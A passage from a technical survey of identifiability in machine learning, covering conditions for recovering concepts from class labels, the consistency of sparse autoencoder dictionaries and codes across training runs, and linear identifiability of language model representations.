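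Zheng and colleagues write the class-dependent concepts as g(c, θ), where θ stands for everything else that varies between photographs. They measure the effect of class j on concept i by the derivative ∂gᵢ/∂cⱼ. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose support is the set of positions where it is non-zero for some photographs. M has a 1 in exactly these positions.

### Why blended concepts need more links

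Suppose a second model fits the data exactly. As before, some invertible function t translates the true concepts into its learned ones, ẑ = t(z). By the chain rule,

∂ẑᵥ/∂cⱼ = Σₖ (∂ẑᵥ/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂cⱼ).

If a learned coordinate depends on concept k, and class j affects concept k, then class j will normally affect the learned coordinate. A coordinate that mixes several concepts will therefore normally be affected by every class that affects any of them.

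Zheng and colleagues use an example with three concepts and four classes:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This matrix has seven 1s. A coordinate that blends z₁ and z₂ is linked to all four classes, so replacing z₁ with the blend raises the number of 1s to nine. The theorems apply only to learned models with no more links than the true model, which excludes this blend.

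The general proof uses the invertibility of t to pair each learned coordinate with a different true concept on which it depends. The learned coordinate's row must then contain every 1 in that concept's row. Since the learned matrix can't have more 1s in total than M, the two rows in each pair must be identical. This proves Proposition 2 of the paper, which states that M can be recovered up to the order of its rows.

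It also lets a learned coordinate depend on another concept only if every class that affects that concept also affects the coordinate. It follows directly that if class i has a concept that class j lacks, the learned version of that concept does not depend on any of class j's concepts (Theorem 1).

For example, class c₁ has concepts z₁ and z₃, while c₃ has z₂ and z₃. Comparing them shows that the learned z₁ doesn't depend on z₂ or z₃, and that the learned z₂ doesn't depend on z₁ or z₃. Comparing c₁ with c₂, which has only z₂, separates z₁ and z₃ from z₂ but may leave z₁ and z₃ mixed with each other.

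Corollary 1 extends this to comparisons among several classes. Among c₂, c₃ and c₄, only c₄ has z₁. z₂ and z₃ each appear in at least one of the other two classes, so the learned z₁ depends on neither z₂ nor z₃.

The argument would fail if effects cancelled out. If c₄ always raised z₁ and lowered z₂ by the same amount, the blend z₁ + z₂ would stay constant and have no link to c₄. Theorem 1 therefore requires the effects of a class to vary. A class that affects k concepts must have k points at which its lists of effects are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a class that affects the last two of three concepts, with the lists (0, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 4).

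A second condition requires the translation t to be consistent with the learned links at these points. Zheng and colleagues consider both conditions mild and expect them to hold almost always with unlimited data. But the second involves t, so nobody can check it without knowing the true concepts.

### Structural Diversity

To recover every class-dependent concept separately, Theorem 2 adds a condition called Structural Diversity. For each concept, there must be a class that has it, and one or more classes that lack it but together have all the other class-dependent concepts. In the example, all three concepts pass:

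- z₁ occurs in c₁. It is missing from c₃, which has z₂ and z₃.
- z₂ occurs in c₂. It is missing from c₁, which has z₁ and z₃.
- z₃ occurs in c₁. It is missing from c₄, which has z₁ and z₂.

Structural Diversity holds exactly when, for any two concepts, each occurs in some class that lacks the other. If every class with z₃ also had z₁, no class without z₁ could have z₃, so Structural Diversity would fail. Conversely, if the condition holds, each of the other concepts occurs in some class that lacks z₁, and together those classes cover all the concepts except z₁.

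The matrix does not have to be sparse. If there are four classes and four concepts, and each class lacks a different concept, the condition holds even though 12 of the 16 entries are 1.

Under this rule, four classes might be enough for six concepts, because we can give each concept a different pair of classes, and no pair contains another. The earlier theorem about recorded side information requires 2n + 1 environments for n Gaussian concepts, so six concepts would need 13. Zheng and colleagues replace this condition with conditions on derivatives.

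Under these assumptions, Theorem 2 recovers the class-dependent concepts element-wise and the background concepts as a single block.

Separating the background requires one more condition. For every set of concept values that has positive probability and isn't defined by the background alone, some pair of classes must give the set different probabilities. Zheng and colleagues explain this condition as requiring at least two classes with different distributions, but that requirement is much weaker and would be easy to satisfy.

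No finite number of classes can satisfy this condition. Suppose a concept is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of two classes, and its mean is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The probability of a value between 0 and 1 is then about 0.34 in both classes. A theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov implies that a set with equal probability in every class also exists for any larger finite number of classes with smooth densities. A weaker condition may be enough for the proof, but the identifiability theorem as written requires infinitely many class values.

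Proposition 1 separates the background concepts from each other by restricting how they affect the pixels. For each background concept, there must be a group of pixels that all depend on it and have no other background concept in common. The learned model must also have no more links between background concepts and pixels than the true one. Zheng and colleagues expect the condition to hold because there are many more pixels than background concepts. But if lighting and the tint of the water both affect every pixel, no group of pixels can separate them.

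### Where Structural Diversity fails

"Predator" and "sleek body" have identical rows in the aquarium example. The only class without predators is "turtle", which also lacks sleek bodies, so Structural Diversity fails for both concepts.

This ambiguity can occur when, for example, each concept is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for sharks and 1 for turtles. The 45-degree rotation again fits the data exactly, and the blended model has the same links as the true one. Structural Diversity would require two more kinds of animal, such as an octopus, which hunts but isn't sleek, and a sleek fish that eats algae.

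Local comparison still separates some concepts from others. The learned coordinates for "predator" and "sleek body" may mix with each other, but they do not depend on "ocean" or "shell". The learned coordinate for "shell" does not depend on any of the other three concepts.

"Ocean" fails for a different reason. Both classes have it, so there is no class without it to compare against. The learned "ocean" could include some of "shell" without gaining a link, because "ocean" is already linked to both classes. Theorem 2 therefore gives no guarantee, and Zheng and colleagues describe concepts shared by similar classes as unidentifiable.

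This is too pessimistic for "ocean", because their model also assumes that concepts are independent within each class. When shell size and the other two concepts are fixed, the learned "ocean" is a function of the true one. Within the turtle photographs, this function turns the true distribution of "ocean" into the learned one. By independence, neither distribution changes with shell size. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can turn the first distribution into the second, so the function can't change with shell size either. The same reasoning applies to the other two concepts, so the learned "ocean" depends only on the true one.

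The argument would not work for two concepts that both occur in every class, because their rows would be identical. The argument suggests that the model may only require every concept to have a different row, which is weaker than Structural Diversity.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle classes that are too similar. If all dog breeds share features such as "barks" and "furry", comparing breeds cannot isolate those features. They say that such cases still require linear or additive models and the object-centred assumptions discussed earlier.

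### How general are the theorems?

The theorems are a real advance in that they do not require Gaussian concepts, a linear mixing function or any other named family. They still assume that f is smooth, invertible and noise-free, that the concepts have smooth, positive densities, and that the learned model fits the distribution exactly. The learned model must also have the right number of class-dependent concepts and no more links than the true model.

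Some of these assumptions are common in the field, and a few can be relaxed. Zheng and colleagues note that a standard technique extends the model to additive noise. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case of noise that can take any form and depend on the hidden variables.

Independence within a class is a more restrictive assumption. Zheng and colleagues defend it with the example of "wings" and "feathers", which are related across animals but, they expect, independent once we know that the animal is a bird. Other concepts remain related within a class. Older turtles have both larger shells and longer flippers, so shell size and flipper length are correlated even among photographs of turtles.

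The zeros in M are also a strong assumption. A zero means that the class has no effect on the concept, which is different from the animal lacking it. If turtles and jellyfish both have a zero for "sleek body", sleekness must have exactly the same distribution in both classes. Even a small difference would turn at least one of the zeros into a 1. Real classes probably differ slightly in most respects, which would fill M with 1s and make its rows identical.

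Some concepts are the same across several classes because no animal in those classes has the feature. For example, neither sharks nor jellyfish have shells. But shell size is then always zero in those classes, which violates the assumption of a smooth, positive density.

The most serious problem is that the proofs differentiate with respect to the class, which requires the class to vary continuously. Classes in real datasets are discrete. For example, a photograph either shows a turtle or doesn't, and no dataset contains animals partway between a turtle and something else.

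Suppose body length and fin size are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and each of four species shifts only their averages. The table shows the shifts before and after a 45-degree rotation, and the number of links each species needs.

| Species | Shift in length and fin size | Links | Shift after rotation | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | (1.4, 1.4) | 2 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 | (−1.4, 1.4) | 2 |
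| C | (2, 2) | 2 | (0, 2.8) | 1 |
| D | (2, −2) | 2 | (2.8, 0) | 1 |

Both models fit the labelled data exactly, satisfy Structural Diversity, and need six links. If we add a fifth species with a shift of (1, 1), the true model needs eight links and the blended one needs only seven. A method that minimises the number of links would then choose the blended model.

This does not contradict Theorem 1, which requires the effects of species C to point in two linearly independent directions because C affects two concepts. Here, C shifts both concepts by the same amount in every photograph. The condition would still hold if the effects varied for label values between 0 and 1, and they could. But nobody has photographs with such labels, so we can't determine from the data whether the theorem applies.

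The proof also assumes that the two models produce matching concept values from the same c and θ, but an exact fit only guarantees that their distributions match for each class.

An earlier line of work deals with discrete variables more carefully. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) studies hidden factors that depend on only a few observed variables or past factors. In the paper's example, a camera films a robot, a ball and a tree, and the robot's controls are also recorded. The controls directly affect only the robot, which helps separate its position from those of the ball and the tree.

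Lachapelle and colleagues start from probability densities, so they do not need to match individual values of the concepts. They prove separate theorems for continuous variables, such as a control signal, and discrete ones, such as the index of an experiment. Each theorem has its own condition on how strongly the variable must influence the hidden factors.

Their results use the same kind of containment rule as Structural Diversity. When only the observed variables supply the sparse links, two factors can stay mixed only if every variable that affects one also affects the other. They published a shorter version of the theory in 2022, before the work on classes. Zheng and colleagues apply the central mechanism to classes and concepts, and add guarantees for background concepts, which do not depend on the class.

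### Tests on synthetic data and images

In their synthetic experiments, Zheng and colleagues drew concepts from Gaussian distributions with mean zero and variances between 0.5 and 3, and mixed them with an invertible neural network. Each dataset had 10,000 examples. They fitted another invertible network by maximum likelihood and penalized the sizes of the entries in M, as a practical substitute for penalizing the number of links.

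They compared data that satisfied Structural Diversity with data that had no structural restriction. Over ten runs, the MCC was higher and varied less when the condition held. They report these scores only in plots. The pattern was the same when they added the restrictions from Proposition 1 and separated all the concepts, including the background ones.

Another experiment compared data that satisfied the paper's conditions with data that partly violated older ones. One case had only n + 1 environments instead of 2n + 1. In another, up to half of the concepts violated a condition on how concepts affect the observations. Recovery was unreliable in both cases and better in data that satisfied Structural Diversity.

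These comparisons support the claim that the pattern of links matters, but they are weaker evidence that the concepts can have any smooth distribution, because all the concepts were Gaussian. Zheng and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by comparing average MCCs on synthetic data. Computing an MCC requires the true concepts, so someone with real photographs could not choose the strength this way.

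They then trained models on five image datasets. For each dataset, they took coordinates that varied a lot, changed them one at a time and looked at the reconstructed images. On pictures of clothing, they identified coordinates for a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, and for a boot's heel height, ankle width and toe width. On handwritten digits, they found coordinates for angle, height and thickness. On photographs of flowers, one coordinate seemed to represent blooming across different scenes.

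These concepts had no ground truth, and people chose the names after seeing the images. The inspection shows that some coordinates have visible and fairly specific effects, but a small effect on something else would be easy to miss, so a coordinate may contain more than the concept in its name.

The digit results are also difficult to attribute to the theory. People can write any digit at different angles and with different thicknesses. Comparing classes cannot separate these two properties if they depend on every digit, because their rows in M are then identical, or if they depend on none, because they then belong to the background. Something else, such as the design of the network, may explain why they appeared in separate coordinates.

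Concepts separated less cleanly in photographs of faces. The coordinate for age changed the skin, eyes and face shape together, and the one for make-up changed lipstick, eye shadow and powder. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a failure of Structural Diversity, which leaves only groups of concepts recoverable. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true M for these faces. The theory is consistent with both separate and mixed coordinates, so neither result tests it.

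Zheng and colleagues also report two measures of disentanglement, a mutual information gap of 8.135 and a DCI score of 16.533, and call the result strong. Both measures normally run from 0 to 1, so these figures are presumably percentages. If so, the scores are about 0.08 and 0.17, near the bottom of the scale.

### Comparing pixels instead of classes

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea without class labels in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, by comparing groups of observed variables, such as pixels. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind identifiability theorems can rarely be verified and that most guarantees fail under mild violations, so they ask what can still be recovered under weaker assumptions.

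Each group depends on a set of hidden factors. If one group depends on light and shell size, and another on light and water colour, the factors divide into a shared part (light) and a part specific to each group (shell size for the first, water colour for the second). The main theorem is claimed to show that these parts can be separated from each other. It requires a smooth, invertible mixing function, sufficiently varied derivatives, and a learned model with no more links between factors and pixels than the true one. If the groups overlap in enough different ways, each factor is in a part of its own, and the theorem implies that all the factors can be recovered element-wise.

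Part of this claim fails without a further assumption. Suppose the first pixel depends on light and shell size, and the second only on light. We can replace shell size with the sum of shell size and light, and adjust the mixing function to compensate. The first pixel still depends on two factors and the second on one, so the number of links is the same, but the new "shell" factor contains light. The proof excludes this case by treating the two factors as independent, which the theorem does not assume. The learned light factor still does not contain shell size, so the separation works in one direction.

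The image experiments are more informative than the earlier ones because they used three datasets with known factors. The team added a penalty on the links between factors and pixels to three existing methods, and scored each method with and without it on two measures of disentanglement. The average score rose with the penalty in 16 of the 18 comparisons. One variational autoencoder's DCI score on images of simple shapes rose from 0.484 to 0.575. However, each average came from only three random seeds, and many of the gains were smaller than the variation between seeds.

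## When do sparse autoencoders recover the same concepts?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no class labels to compare, so it relies on sparsity, the assumption that each activation needs only a few of the available concepts. Sparsity can determine the concepts only under conditions on the dictionary and the data that are hard to check for a language model. In practice, two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn partly different dictionaries, and even SAEs with similar dictionaries can use them differently.

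### An estimator for dictionary learning

Dictionary learning assumes that each activation vector has the form

x = Dz + noise,

where the columns of D are the atoms and the code z has at most k non-zero weights. Both D and z are unknown. In a typical experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, x has 768 coordinates, D has 4,096 atoms and k is 40.

Classical methods such as K-SVD alternate between two steps. They hold the dictionary fixed and search for a good k-sparse code for each activation, then hold the codes fixed and improve the dictionary. The search is slow, since there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. An SAE replaces it with a single pass through an encoder,

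z = TopK(W(x − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce the squared reconstruction error. According to Barez and colleagues, speed is the main advantage of SAEs over the classical methods, which can still find better dictionaries in some cases.

An SAE therefore estimates D and z, and it can fail in two ways. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes them by examining when an activation determines its code, given a known dictionary, and when the data determine the dictionary.

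### Two codes for the same activation

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three atoms:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2.

With k = 2, the activation (2, 1) has two codes with positive weights:

(2, 1) = 2·d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + √2·d₃.

Suppose d₁ is labelled "French", d₂ "legal" and d₃ "French legal text". The codes 2·d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2·d₃ both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two atoms, so we cannot choose between them by reconstruction error or the sparsity limit. But removing "legal" changes the activation to (2, 0) under the first code and has no effect under the second, where "legal" already has zero weight.

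Some SAEs penalise the total weight (an L1 penalty) instead of fixing k, which breaks this tie. The weights add up to 3 in one code and about 2.41 in the other, d₁ + √2·d₃, so the penalty selects the second. The code is then unique, but it would be wrong if the language model had represented "French" and "legal" separately.

The dictionary is also ambiguous, because any two atoms that point in different directions can represent every activation in this plane. Sparsity is a real restriction in 768 dimensions, because 40 atoms span only a small part of the space.

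*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical theorem that shows when this restriction is enough. The theorem assumes the spark condition, which means that different k-sparse codes always produce different activations. For a dictionary of d atoms, there is then a set of k·C(d, k)² sparse codes whose activations determine the dictionary up to order and scale, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from d.

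For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that number exceeds 10¹⁹⁰, far more than any dataset contains. It is about 940,000 even for the 16 atoms and k = 3 in one of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments, which used only 50,000 examples. Their TopK SAE still recovered the true dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, so the theorem requires much more data than easy cases need.

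Song and colleagues also argue that TopK training directly optimises for the theorem's conditions, but this claim is too strong. Their argument holds only if the encoder returns the original code f when given the activation Df, whereas training only rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations in the data. In the example above, an encoder can reconstruct (2, 1) perfectly and still return the wrong code.

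### How much changes between runs?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then paired the atoms of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once for the decoder vectors, which are the atoms themselves, and once for the encoder vectors, which detect them. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

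Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 atoms, shared only 42 per cent of them. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 atoms shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of each one's atoms had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unshared atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss concepts a person would recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

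Song and colleagues are more optimistic. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between runs. They argue that researchers should report such scores routinely, because if an atom disappears in the next run, findings about it are hard to replicate and the work of interpreting it is hard to reuse.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Song and colleagues average the similarity of the decoder vectors, with no threshold and no test of the encoder. If 60 of 100 atoms match perfectly and the other 40 have a similarity of 0.5, the average is 0.80, but the stricter definition counts at most 60 atoms as shared.

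The measures probably do not explain the whole difference, because about 83 per cent of the pairs in Song and colleagues' data had a similarity above 0.58. The set-ups also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. Song and colleagues also trained on a different part of the network and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

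The two teams also rank the architectures differently. Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant the most consistent on Pythia.

### Rare concepts and dictionary size

Similarity also varied widely between atoms around the 0.80 average. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, atoms active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, compared with 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times per million. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would therefore have the least reason to trust a single run. A language model also rated how close in meaning the descriptions of matched atoms were. The average score was 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar group, but only 4.1 for pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58.

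The number of atoms also affects whether SAEs agree. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 concepts and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The learned dictionaries matched the true concepts well (an MCC of 0.95) but each other less well (0.77). They explain that several atoms can be good matches for one concept, so different runs can learn different ones. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because the comparison with the true concepts uses only the best 80 atoms, while the comparison between runs includes the extra ones. With 80 atoms for 800 concepts, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so it is hard to tell whether disagreement between runs comes from too many atoms, too few, or something else.

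### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require independent runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes. In the example with three atoms, two SAEs could learn the same dictionary but encode the activation (2, 1) differently, one using d₁ and d₂ and the other using d₁ and d₃. Their codes would share only one of the three atoms used.

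Their Theorem 3.2 generalises this by constructing a dictionary for which any continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different atoms on some inputs. All the atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions, and two pairs of them span the same plane, so an encoder can swap one pair for the other.

The theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. It does not show that trained SAEs have dictionaries arranged badly enough to make their codes unstable, so the paper's claim that different runs are "likely" to disagree depends on its experiments.

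Those experiments support the claim on Pythia-160M. Two TopK SAEs had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. Nelson and colleagues then matched the atoms and divided the number active in both codes by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.398, meaning the codes shared about 23 of the 40 atoms active in each.

### Restricted isometry

The standard way to exclude ambiguous codes is to require that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* of order s if, for every code z with at most s non-zero weights,

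(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, two different k-sparse codes can't give the same activation. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes that give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero weights, so the left-hand inequality implies z = z′. In the example, the two codes differ by (1, 1, −√2). The dictionary maps this difference to zero even though its squared length is 4, so the property fails.

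Checking the property would mean testing every set of 2k atoms, which is infeasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore test only combinations that occur in the data. In their approximate version, they combine the atoms active for one input with those active for another and require the inequality to hold for codes that use this combined set. The guarantee therefore covers only the distribution that supplied the inputs, and it might fail on unusual prompts that activate new combinations.

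Under this condition, Theorem 3.6 shows that two accurate SAEs must nearly agree. With two active atoms per input, "French" and "legal" span one plane, and "French" and "medical" span another. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must have pairs of atoms that span nearly the same planes. The original two planes meet in a line in the direction of "French", so any accurate SAE must have an atom close to that line. The proof applies this argument to every atom and then shows that the codes nearly match too.

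The argument explains why the theorem needs varied data:

- *Sufficient richness*: for every atom, some two inputs must have that atom in common and no others. Any two atoms must also occur separately, in inputs that share no atoms at all.
- *Sufficient diversity*: when a given set of atoms is active, their weights must vary independently enough to fill a region with positive volume. If "French" always had exactly twice the weight of "legal", the activations would lie on a line and would not determine the plane.

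Richness fails if two concepts always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions. Comparisons between classes fail for the same reason when two concepts occur in exactly the same classes.

After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original diversity condition was too weak, because the varied examples must also activate a common set of atoms in the other SAE. Adding this requirement repairs the proof. Lean has checked the main geometric argument, but not the step that derives that argument's assumptions from the probability distribution.

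### How accurate must the SAE be?

For two SAEs whose reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, the theorem guarantees that a single reordering of the atoms, with some sign flips, nearly aligns both the dictionaries and the codes. If everything else stays fixed, the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does.

However, the proof only works if ε is already very small. The limit depends on δ, k and the diversity of the codes. In the most favourable case, with perpendicular atoms and codes as varied as possible, it works out at

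ε ≤ 1/(24√k)

for activations of length 1. With k = 40, the error must be below about 0.7 per cent of the activation's length.

No SAE in the paper is that accurate. The best result on Pythia-160M was a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of about 38 per cent of the activation's length. The best result on synthetic data was 0.001, or about 3 per cent. The theorem therefore guides the design of SAEs but does not certify any that Nelson and colleagues trained.

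### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues change the standard TopK design in three ways.

TopK usually allows only positive weights, so a dictionary may need one atom for a direction and another for its opposite. These two atoms violate the isometry condition, because adding them with equal weights gives zero. AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and allows them to be negative, so one atom can represent both directions.

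Adding a penalty on overlapping atoms to the loss favours dictionaries that satisfy the approximate isometry condition. Nelson and colleagues call AbsTopK with this penalty iSAE, for "identifiable SAE".

An encoder that makes a single pass can get the weights wrong when atoms overlap. For example, if it takes the dot product of the activation (2, 1) with each atom, it gives d₁ a weight of 2 and d₃ a weight of 2.12. The correct weights for this pair are 1 and 1.41. Both scores are too high because each includes some of the other atom's contribution. The new encoder makes five passes and uses each code to correct the next. In the paper, this version is called iSAE-ME.

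The team tested the changes on synthetic data generated from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time, and on activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. "Overlap" in the table is the average overlap of active atoms between runs.

| Variant | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
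| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On the synthetic data, iSAE-ME activates almost exactly the same atoms in every run. The comparison with TopK is unfair, though, because the synthetic codes contain negative weights, and TopK would need about twice as many atoms to represent them. On harder synthetic data, where the true directions come in clusters, the overlap was 0.873 for iSAE-ME and 0.149 for TopK.

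The synthetic results also show that the encoder affects how well runs agree. When Nelson and colleagues used a classical search algorithm to compute new codes from the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap between runs rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The dictionaries were already good enough for stable codes, but the one-pass encoder could not find those codes.

### Why the gains do not carry over

On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME again has the lowest error, but its overlap of 0.375 is slightly below the standard TopK model's. AbsTopK has a higher error than TopK but far more overlap, at 0.631, or about 31 of 40 atoms. So a lower reconstruction error is not evidence that an SAE is more stable, at least at these error levels.

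This does not contradict Theorem 3.6, which applies only to much smaller errors. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mainly optimisation, meaning that training settles on different imperfect solutions. They also think 4,096 atoms may be too few. Another possibility is that real activations are not combinations of 40 fixed directions, in which case there may be no single right dictionary.

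The classical algorithm's better search revealed that the synthetic dictionaries were stable, but on Pythia it made the codes less consistent, with the overlap for AbsTopK falling from 0.631 to 0.398. This gives some support to the view that real activations differ from synthetic ones.

The choice of measure affects the ranking here as well. Overlap counts a barely active atom the same as a strongly active one, so Nelson and colleagues also measured the distance between matched codes, relative to their average length. On Pythia, this distance was 0.297 for iSAE-ME and 0.492 for TopK, so iSAE-ME gave closer codes across runs even though its runs had slightly fewer active atoms in common. AbsTopK was best on this measure too, at 0.212.

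The isometry penalty had mixed effects. On Pythia, it improved the score for overlapping atoms from 0.183 to 0.114 but reduced the overlap of active atoms from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, it raised the overlap of active atoms from 0.524 to 0.585.

The paper treats the isometry scores as evidence that trained dictionaries satisfy the approximate condition, but the scores are averages and the condition concerns the worst case. For a set of 80 atoms, the score measures how far the factor by which the dictionary stretches codes is from 1, averaged over 80 perpendicular directions. If the dictionary mapped seven of these directions to zero, the codes would not be unique, but the score could still be as low as 0.10. Eighty random atoms in 768 dimensions would also score about 0.10, and they would normally satisfy the condition. A score of 0.114 is therefore compatible with either case.

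Stability also did not make the SAEs more useful. AbsTopK, the most stable variant, had the worst result on three of the four downstream tests in a benchmark, including how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructed activations. Some differences were very small, such as accuracy at detecting known concepts, which ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes changing the training procedure instead. It hypothesizes that poor codes in the middle of training push the dictionary in different directions in different runs. Its method, ConSDL, therefore computes each activation's code by sparse coding before every dictionary update, much as the classical methods do. The paper reports more consistent dictionaries and codes on several vision and language models. This is encouraging, but the Pythia results for iSAE-ME show that a more powerful encoder alone does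 not guarantee more agreement.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the difference between the activations of two related inputs. If the activation is x = Ac, where c lists the concept values, then a second input with concepts c̃ gives

x̃ − x = A(c̃ − c).

Subtracting one input's activation from another's cancels out the concepts that have the same value in both. If the inputs differ in only a few concepts, the difference is sparse even when each activation combines many concepts.

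*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) explains why finding a separate steering vector for each concept requires more than linear identifiability. A vector recovered only up to a linear map may mix refusal with formality, so adding it would make the model refuse more often and write more formally. If a method recovers the directions up to order and scale, each vector changes only one concept, and scale affects only the strength and sign of the change.

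We could separate the mixed vectors by undoing the linear map, but learning that map requires, for every concept of interest, pairs that differ only in that concept. Such pairs are hard to collect for language, because rewriting a request so that the model refuses it usually changes the topic or tone as well. Pairs that differ in several concepts are easier to find, but the changes have to vary from pair to pair. If refusal and formality always changed together by the same amounts, the differences would contain only one combined direction.

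All of these methods analyze a language model that has already been trained. Barez and colleagues also describe attempts to train networks to be sparse, for example in their features or weights. That might bring the activations closer to what the theorems assume, but two concepts that always occur together in the text would still be inseparable.

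## What does next-token prediction guarantee about a language model's concepts?

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) without being told which concepts to use, but its predictions still restrict its representation. If two models of the same width give every token the same probability in every context, their last-layer activations normally differ only by a single linear map. This guarantees agreement between models up to that map, but connecting the activations to concepts such as "refusal" requires assumptions about how text is generated.

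### Why equal probabilities imply a linear map

Let x be the text so far and y a possible next token. The model turns x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which are the activations of its last layer. It also stores a list of M numbers, g(y), for each token. The probability of y is proportional to

exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two models of this form. To turn the scores into probabilities, a model divides them by their sum over all tokens. This sum cancels if we compare y with a reference token y₀:

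log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If a second model, with f̃ and g̃, gives the same probabilities, then

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).

Each token supplies one such equation. Take M tokens, and let their differences from y₀ be the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L̃ for the second. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

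f(x) = A f̃(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ.

The matrix A contains only token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

For example, let M = 2, and suppose the log-odds of "shell" and "fin" relative to the reference token are 3 and 1 in some context. If the first model's token differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activations must be (3, 1). If the second model's are (1, 1) and (1, −1), its activations must be (2, 1), because 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. In every context, the second model's first coordinate is the average of the first model's two coordinates.

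The diversity condition requires L and L̃ to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in M independent directions. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 activations in its last layer and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum. Roeder and colleagues add that random initial weights and training updates should almost never produce exactly dependent vectors.

A linear probe transfers between the two models. If w·f(x) + b predicts refusal in the first model, a probe with weights Aᵀw and the same b gives the same output in the second. Steering at the last layer also transfers, since adding v to f(x) has the same effect as adding A⁻¹v to f̃(x). But the meaning of a single coordinate does not transfer, because A can mix all the coordinates. A can also change the angles between directions, so two concepts may have perpendicular directions in one model but not in the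 other.

To test the theorem, Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four GPT-2 models of different sizes. After the best linear alignment, the models' activations correlated much more strongly in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This fits the theorem, although its assumptions do not strictly hold because the four models have different widths and do not give identical probabilities. The theorem does not cover the earlier layers, where researchers often train SAEs and look for steering vectors.

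### Linear properties that all or none of the models share

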